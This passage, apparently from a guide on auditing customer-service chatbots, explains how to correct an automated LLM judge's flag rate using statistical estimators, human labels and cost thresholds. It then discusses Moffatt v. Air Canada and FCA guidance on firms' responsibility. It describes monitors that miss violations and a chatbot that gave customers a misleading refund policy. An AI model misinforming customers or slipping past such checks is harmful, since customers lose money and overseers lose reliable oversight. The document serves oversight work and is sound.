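If the hotel knows its judge's recall and specificity, it can work out the true rate from the flagged rate. Flags come from violations that the judge catches and compliant replies that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the true rate gives:

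flagged rate = true rate × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the hotel, it gives (0.03435 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.00435 / 0.87 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent, which is the true violation rate.

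The result depends heavily on the specificity. Here is what the hotel would get from the same 3,435 flags if it had the wrong figures for its judge:

| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 (both correct) | 0.50% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.56% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.63% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.66% |

An error of ten points in recall barely changes the estimate, but an error of one point in specificity more than triples it or makes it negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that an impossible result means the assumed recall and specificity don't fit the flagged rate. A judge with a specificity of 0.96 would flag about 4 percent of replies even if none broke a rule. The hotel can tell that a negative estimate is wrong, but 1.63 percent looks plausible, so it could miss that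 error.

### A gate that flags nothing

The formula also fails for a gate that never flags anything, like the ordering agent's gate in *Catching One in Five*. Zero flags could mean that there were no violations or that the gate can't detect them. If it can't detect them, its recall is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, and any true violation rate would produce zero flags.

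If the hotel's judge has been shown to catch 90 percent of violations and it flags none of 100,000 replies, there are probably very few violations. But the hotel can only know the judge's recall if people have independently labelled some replies.

### Measuring recall and specificity

To measure both, the hotel has people label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares their labels with those verdicts. A random sample of 1,000 replies would contain only about five violations. If the judge caught four of the five, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall would run from 28 to 99 percent.

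Most of the violations are in the flagged replies, but having people read only those measures precision and gives no information about misses. Suppose people read all 3,435 flagged replies and find 450 violations, but the judge missed another 50. If they then read 1,000 randomly chosen passed replies, they would find no violations about 60 percent of the time.

The hotel can use the rule of three to see how much this result proves. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If something hasn't happened in n cases, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. So up to 0.3 percent of the passed replies, or about 290, could be violations. The judge's recall could then be as low as 61 percent, and the true violation rate as high as 0.74 percent.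 The hotel would have to read more passed replies to narrow these estimates.

To find more violations for the same amount of reading, Dobi and colleagues give content a higher chance of selection if many people saw it or another model rated it as risky. They then weight each selected item to cancel out its higher or lower chance of selection. In three policy areas, adding the risk rating increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. Content rated low-risk must keep some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out whatever the risk model misses.

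*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that some weighted estimates were far too high because a single rare failure largely determined the result. But with the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures in most of the tests.

### How sampling error carries through

The estimated violation rate inherits the uncertainty in the flagged rate, the recall and the specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine them like this:

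variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × S(1 − S)/c + T² × R(1 − R)/v] / (R + S − 1)²

F is the flagged rate, T the estimated true rate, S the specificity and R the recall. The judge has scored n replies, and people have labelled c compliant replies and v violations to measure its errors.

Suppose the hotel has labels for 1,000 compliant replies and 100 violations. The standard error (the square root of the variance) is then 0.62 percentage points, which is more than the 0.5 percent the hotel wants to estimate. Almost 99 percent of the variance comes from the specificity estimate. Labelling more violations would improve the recall estimate but hardly change the estimated violation rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample and using the results to decide how many labels of each kind to collect.

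Edwards and colleagues describe a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered the estimated rate from 5.3 to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

### How many violations does the judge have to catch?

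The rule of three also applies to missed violations. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a judge misses fewer than 1 percent of violations, a company has to test it on about 300 known violations without a miss. A judge that missed 1 percent would have only a 5 percent chance of catching all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the judge misses one, the company needs about 473 known violations to make the same claim. With 50 violations and no misses, the miss rate could still be almost 6 percent.

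Even a judge that misses just 1 violation in 1,000 has only a 74 percent chance of catching all 300 and passing the test.

Finding 300 violations is also difficult. At the hotel's violation rate, people would have to read about 60,000 randomly chosen replies. Collecting violations from the judge's own flags would be much quicker, but it wouldn't show how often the judge misses violations, because the sample would include only those it caught. Planted violations are easy to produce, but the result then applies only to violations like them.

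### When a judge improves on a human sample

A company can estimate the violation rate without the judge by having people label a random sample of replies. If they find five violations in 1,000 replies, the estimate is 0.5 percent. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of adding the judge's verdicts to such a sample. They assume that the labelled replies were chosen at random from those the judge is scoring.

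One method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), takes the judge's flagged rate and subtracts the judge's average error in the human sample. A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human result instead:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's flagged rate on unlabelled replies − its flagged rate on labelled replies)

The adjustment corrects for a labelled sample that happens to contain too many or too few violations. Suppose people find violations in 0.70 percent of the labelled replies, and the judge flags 3.8 percent of the labelled replies but 3.4 percent of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample then probably contains slightly too many violations. λ sets how much weight the judge's verdicts get, and its best value for the hotel is about 0.13, which lowers the estimate by 0.05 points, to 0.65 percent. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay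 at about 0.70 percent.

Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples and the best λ, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be under their assumptions. PPI comes next and Rogan–Gladen last. Their formulas give these approximate margins of error for the hotel, with 1,000 human labels and the judge's verdicts on the other 99,000 replies:

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
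| Human labels alone | ±0.44 |
| PPI++ | ±0.41 |
| PPI | ±1.07 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.23 |

The best method, PPI++, is barely better than ignoring the judge, and the other two are much worse. With PPI++, 1,000 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,130 labels would without the judge. That figure would rise to about 3,700 if the judge's specificity were 99.9 percent, or to about 3,800 if the judge were unchanged but 20 percent of replies broke a rule. In both cases, most flags would be real violations, so a flag would be much more informative.

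Chen and colleagues tested only rates higher than the hotel's. Their simulations used true rates of 10 to 90 percent, and their real data came from people choosing between two chatbots' answers, with each chatbot winning about half the time. On that data, PPI++ gave intervals about a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen's. For some pairs of chatbots, intervals based on the uncorrected verdicts missed the true rate in all 1,000 trials. With only five violations in a sample, even the PPI++ interval may be unreliable, because its guarantee depends on large samples.

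### Showing that the rate is below a limit

Sometimes the company only needs to show that the violation rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test also assumes that people labelled a random sample of the replies in question, and that the judge is more likely to flag a violation than a compliant reply. The company uses the human labels to estimate the judge's recall and false alarm rate, then calculates the share of replies the judge would flag if the true violation rate were exactly at the limit.

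If the chatbot's true violation rate were exactly at the 1 percent limit, the hotel's judge would flag 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.01 = 3.87 percent of replies. The company subtracts a safety margin for sampling error from this figure and certifies the chatbot only if the flagged rate is below the result. With 1,000 labelled compliant replies and 100 labelled violations, the margin is 0.89 percentage points, so the flagged rate must be below 2.98 percent. The judge flagged 3.44 percent, so the chatbot fails, although its true violation rate is half the limit.

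More human labels would shrink the margin. The hotel would need roughly 4,400 labelled compliant replies before its chatbot had an even chance of passing. A test scored entirely by people would need only about 1,100 randomly chosen replies.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps. With large samples, their test is more likely than a purely human one to certify a chatbot that meets the limit L if:

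(R − f)² > [L² × R(1 − R)/T + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − T)] / [T(1 − T)]

Here f is the judge's false alarm rate, and R and T are the recall and true rate as before. For the hotel, the left side is 0.76 and the right side is 6.1, so the judge makes the test worse. With a true rate of 20 percent and a limit of 25 percent, the right side falls to 0.30, so the same judge improves the test. At the hotel's actual violation rate, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.8 percent to improve the test.

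The method guarantees that the chance of certifying a chatbot that breaks the limit stays near a level the company chooses, such as 5 percent. Feng and colleagues call this a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the method may be less accurate for rare failures. In their experiments, methods based on PPI usually certified more of the models that met the limit than their test did. The advantage of their test is that it reports the judge's recall and false alarm rate, so a company can see why its chatbot failed.

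### When the replies or the judge change

All of these corrections depend on human labels that still describe current conditions. Suppose the hotel's true violation rate doubles to 1 percent while its judge's recall and specificity stay the same. The judge then flags 3.87 percent of replies, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator correctly gives 1 percent. PPI++ with last month's human sample gives only about 0.56 percent, because it starts from the old human result. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

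Rogan–Gladen fails when the judge's error rates change. If guests start asking about a new loyalty scheme and the judge's specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.96, the flagged rate rises to 4.43 percent. The old error rates then give an estimate of 1.6 percent, although the true rate is still 0.5 percent.

A new version of the chatbot can have the same effect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a study from the jobs site Indeed, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of human labels, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate (confidence interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 or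 15 points.

The hotel therefore needs fresh human labels when it changes its chatbot, but it can test a new judge on the old ones.

Pinterest has people check a random part of each day's sample. When the measured rate jumps, it reruns the labelling and sends the items that most affect the result to experts before accepting the increase as real. Dobi and colleagues are especially wary of increases because, when violations are rare, labelling errors usually push the measured rate up.

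### Choosing a threshold

When a judge returns the probability of a violation, a lower threshold for flagging catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Suppose the hotel's judge has three possible settings, and each false alarm costs €2 in staff time. This is the total cost of mistakes over the 100,000 replies, depending on the cost of a missed violation:

| Setting | Recall | Specificity | Missed | False alarms | Total if a miss costs €50 | €200 | €1,000 |
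|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 0.98 | 0.90 | 10 | 9,950 | €20,400 | €21,900 | €29,900 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.97 | 50 | 2,985 | €8,470 | €15,970 | €55,970 |
| High threshold | 0.70 | 0.996 | 150 | 398 | €8,296 | €30,796 | €150,796 |

Each setting is cheapest at one of the three prices. Moving from the middle setting to the low threshold prevents 40 misses but adds 6,965 false alarms, so it saves money only if a miss costs at least 174 times as much as a false alarm. A promised refund of €240 might justify the middle setting, while a reply that reveals a guest's medical details might justify the low threshold. The hotel can use different thresholds for different rules.

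If the judge's probabilities are accurate, the company can calculate the threshold directly. It should flag a reply when:

probability of a violation > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

With costs of €2 and €200, that means flagging any reply whose probability of being a violation is above about 1 percent. But the judge's stated probabilities may be far off, so the company should check them against human labels. If the judge rates a group of replies as 60 percent likely to be violations but only 13 percent of them are, the company should use 13 percent in the formula.

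The harm from some violations is hard to quantify, especially when the company has a legal duty to prevent them. The company can then set a minimum recall and choose the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms. Pinterest similarly tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping recall above a set level.

Changing the judge's threshold changes its recall and specificity, so the hotel has to measure both again on fresh labelled replies before estimating its violation rate.

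## Legal responsibility and regulators' expectations

Whatever threshold a company chooses, its automated judge will pass some replies that break a rule. Legal rulings and regulators' guidance help show who is legally responsible for those replies and what supervision regulators expect, but they don't measure how accurate automated judges are.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian body that handles small claims, ruled on a refund promise much like the hotel's.

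Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

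Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still didn't get the refund.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct information elsewhere on the website. It also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. Finally, it argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part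 of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

| What Moffatt had to show | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a customer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own policy page |
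| The airline made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another |
| Moffatt lost money as a result | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision imply damages of $670.88, because two of its totals are each wrong by $10.)

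The ruling has limited legal weight because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. It also gives little guidance on what reasonable care would involve. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers had no testing records to assess. A company with good records might have a stronger argument that it took reasonable care, but it would still have to explain how the wrong reply reached the customer.

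### Which checks could have caught the error?

The ruling does not depend on automated scoring, so applying it here is a thought experiment. As with the hotel's refund promise, a tone judge, a word list or an automated judge that lacked the policy would probably have passed the reply, because a 90-day claim period sounds like an ordinary company rule.

If the policy page had been in its prompt, an automated judge would only have had to detect that "already travelled" conflicts with a ban on requests after travel. This is easier than checking the hotel's 48-hour rule, because it requires no dates or booking records.

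A judge might still pass the reply because its link directs the customer to the correct policy. That reasoning is close to the argument Rivers rejected, so the rubric should say that a link to the right information doesn't excuse a wrong statement.

The airline may not have needed an automated judge. If the chatbot's answer was prewritten, an employee could have checked it against the policy page before launch and again whenever the policy changed. The airline could also have turned Moffatt's complaint into a test case to catch the same mistake in later versions of the chatbot.

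### The FCA's two pilots

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in the UK. In May 2025 it published *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), a research note by eight of its staff about testing what language models tell consumers. *Money Talks* states that it is meant to stimulate debate and sets no expectations for firms.

In the first pilot, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions of 241 financial and economic terms, with an example for each. FCA staff rated the results from 1 to 5 on accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon and the quality of the example. The automated assessment used two measures instead of a judge model: a readability formula based on sentence length and difficult words, and the similarity in meaning between each definition and one written by a person.

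More than 90 percent of the human ratings were 4 or 5. The best GPT-4 definitions suited readers aged 9 to 10, while the human-written ones suited readers aged 14 to 16. But neither automated measure predicted the total human score. Definitions closer in meaning to the originals were slightly more likely to get a good accuracy rating, possibly because the raters could see the originals.

In the annexes, Ahmed and colleagues count 49 cases in which the two kinds of assessment clearly diverged:

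| Human rating | Automated result | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| High | Meaning far from the original definition | 15 |
| Low | Meaning close to the original definition | 6 |
| High | Harder to read than the original | 21 |
| Low | Much easier to read than the original | 7 |

Simple language sometimes made a definition wrong. One definition suggested that money from a debit card was "magic", and another compared compound interest to replanting money fruit, which doesn't grow the same way.

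Ahmed and colleagues conclude that human and automated assessment complement each other. Experts are better at spotting technical mistakes, but a formula may be better at estimating reading level because experts are used to jargon. Neither fully replaces testing with consumers. They suggest studying judge models next, but add that these would need validation for this use and are unlikely to replace all manual review. The models in the pilot are old, so the quality of their definitions matters less today than this advice about evaluation.

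The second pilot was an online experiment in which people chose a savings account for a fictional saver. Some read human-written questions and answers, some could also use a chatbot with answers written by a language model, and some had only the chatbot. Although the researchers had reviewed the model's answers for accuracy and relevance, people with only the chatbot were worse at choosing the right account, including those who used it a lot. The groups with a chatbot were still more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future.

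The chatbot offered only a few fixed questions, so a live one might have done better. But the result suggests a limit of scoring replies one at a time. A bank's chatbot could give only accurate answers that pass a judge, and customers could still end up with the wrong account. Customer satisfaction ratings might not reveal the problem either.

In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty rules require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA expects firms to check whether customers get those outcomes in practice, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026). Smaller firms can use a narrower set of indicators if they can show how they find and deal with harm. A bank could check whether the accounts customers choose after talking to its chatbot suit them.

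### The Mills Review on firms' responsibility

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (FCA, 2026), makes seven recommendations for the board to consider, so it does not create new rules.

Mills (2026) states in *The Mills Review* that firms are responsible for the services they provide and the outcomes they deliver, including outcomes that involve AI, even when they depend on another company's model. A bank that buys a judge from a supplier would therefore still be responsible for violations the judge misses. Mills also cites the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, as confirming that AI systems have no legal personality and can't be sued. This is consistent with Rivers's view of the Air Canada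 chatbot.

Individual managers can be accountable too. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, named people must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas they run. Mills thinks assurance tools, including checks before launch and during use, could help them do so. A judge could be one of these tools, but Mills's discussion of them doesn't specify which would be enough or how accurate they would have to be. Respondents to the review indicated that clearer guidance on reasonable steps would give firms more confidence.

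That passage, the Air Canada ruling and the FCA research note do not address whether a passing score from an automated judge counts as evidence of compliance. A cautious company should treat the score as a record of one check and keep it with the evidence that the check works.

Mills also writes that it won't be enough to say a person is "in the loop". A firm has to be clear about:

- what the person is supposed to do
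- what information the person receives
- when the person can intervene
- how the firm records challenges to the system
- how the person can escalate a problem

If a bank employee approves flagged replies but sees only the judge's verdict and the chatbot's last message, the bank has human review, but the reviewer can't catch an order placed without confirmation or a refund promise that breaks a policy.

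Since the review, the FCA has published *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good and poor practice meant to help firms apply the existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for AI products that can take actions. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the same basic position as Mills's, that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. The FCA's live tests of firms' AI systems may provide more evidence, and an evaluation is due in early 2027, according to QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA's live AI testing push in UK*.

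According to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*, the FCA has also cited as good practice an AI tool that searches call recordings for signs that a customer may be vulnerable. Finding customers who may need help is a different task from certifying that a call followed the rules.

### The case for checking every reply

The main argument for using judges in compliance is that people can read only a sample. If staff read 3,435 of the hotel's 100,000 replies, chosen at random, they would find about 17 violations. They would find 450, about 26 times as many, if they read the 3,435 that the judge flagged.

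An automated judge can also detect a rare fault sooner. If the chatbot gives the same wrong answer about bereavement discounts in 20 of those 100,000 replies, a random sample of 1 percent has only an 18 percent chance of including any of them (1 − 0.99²⁰). The judge scores all 20, though it will probably flag nearly all or nearly none, because it tends to score similar replies the same way.

Mills expects firms to benefit from monitoring activity continuously instead of relying only on periodic reviews, manual samples or fixed rules. They could then step in earlier when customers are having difficulty.

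### Missed violations, over-reliance and unread warnings

The hotel's automated judge still passes 50 violations, and any of them could lead to a complaint. Moffatt's case was about one reply, and nobody asked how many other customers had received correct information. A judge's high average accuracy might help a company argue that it took reasonable care, but not that a particular reply was correct.

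Staff may also rely on the judge too much. If they assume that passed replies are safe, they may stop reading them, and the judge's misses will go unnoticed until a customer complains. Most of the hotel's flags are false alarms, so reviewers may also get used to dismissing flags and dismiss a real violation. The hotel can test for both problems by adding known violations, some flagged and some passed, to the reviewers' work without telling them which ones they are.

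Correct warnings don't help if nobody acts on them. The ordering agent's judge, for example, wrote notes that its release gate didn't use. Mills recommends that the FCA make sure firms have processes for responding to problems found during operation. Before turning the judge on, the hotel should decide who will handle each type of warning and how quickly.

Unread warnings may also create a legal risk. If the judge flagged a reply and the company did nothing, a customer could use the log to argue that the company should have known about the problem. Withholding the log might not help, because a tribunal could infer that it would not have supported the company's case. Rivers drew that inference when Air Canada failed to provide evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The legal risk isn't a good reason to avoid monitoring, since a company that doesn't look for violations may struggle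 to show that it took reasonable care.

### Four uses of a judge, by risk

How much these problems matter depends on what happens after the judge gives its verdict:

| Use | If the judge misses a violation | If it raises a false alarm | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring trends | The violation rate looks too low | The violation rate looks too high | Recent human labels to correct the rate |
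| Sorting cases for review | Nobody reads the reply unless it is in a random sample | A reviewer loses a few minutes | Enough reviewers, and a random sample of passed replies |
| Blocking replies | The customer receives the reply | The customer waits or gets no answer | Few false alarms and a safe alternative to the blocked reply |
| Final sign-off | The customer receives the reply, and nobody else checks it | An acceptable reply waits or never goes out | High recall on the rule in question, and a way to undo mistakes |

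Using the scores to monitor trends carries the least risk, because no decision about an individual customer depends on them. But a trend can hide a serious fault. Twenty wrong answers about bereavement discounts would raise the hotel's violation rate by only 0.02 percentage points, too little to notice on a chart.

A judge is best at sorting cases for review, which leaves the decision to a person. At two minutes each, the hotel's 3,435 flagged replies would take about 115 hours to read, while all 100,000 replies would take more than 3,300. If staff have only 50 hours, they should start with the rules whose violations do the most harm. They can also read cases on which several judges disagree, an approach GovLLM uses.

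Blocking replies can prevent harm, but the hotel's judge would also stop 2,985 acceptable replies. A guest asking about parking can wait for an answer, but if a bank customer is reporting a stolen card, showing a generic refusal instead could do more harm than the blocked reply. Transferring the customer to a person is usually safest. If nobody is available, the company can prepare a short, approved message for each urgent subject.

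**Final sign-off** is the riskiest use, because the judge's pass replaces human approval. Mills expects firms to automate routine, low-risk work from start to finish when they can reverse the result. Complex complaints, disputed transactions and cases involving possible fraud or financial loss are more likely to need a person. The hotel could let a judge sign off answers about breakfast times, since a mistake would do little harm and the next message can correct it.

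Refunds need more care, and a wrong refusal is harder to notice than a wrong promise. If the chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the guest will ask for the money, and the hotel can honour the promise for €240. If it wrongly refuses one, the guest may believe it and never complain. The hotel should have a person check refusals before they go out, or at least use code to compare each one with the booking record.
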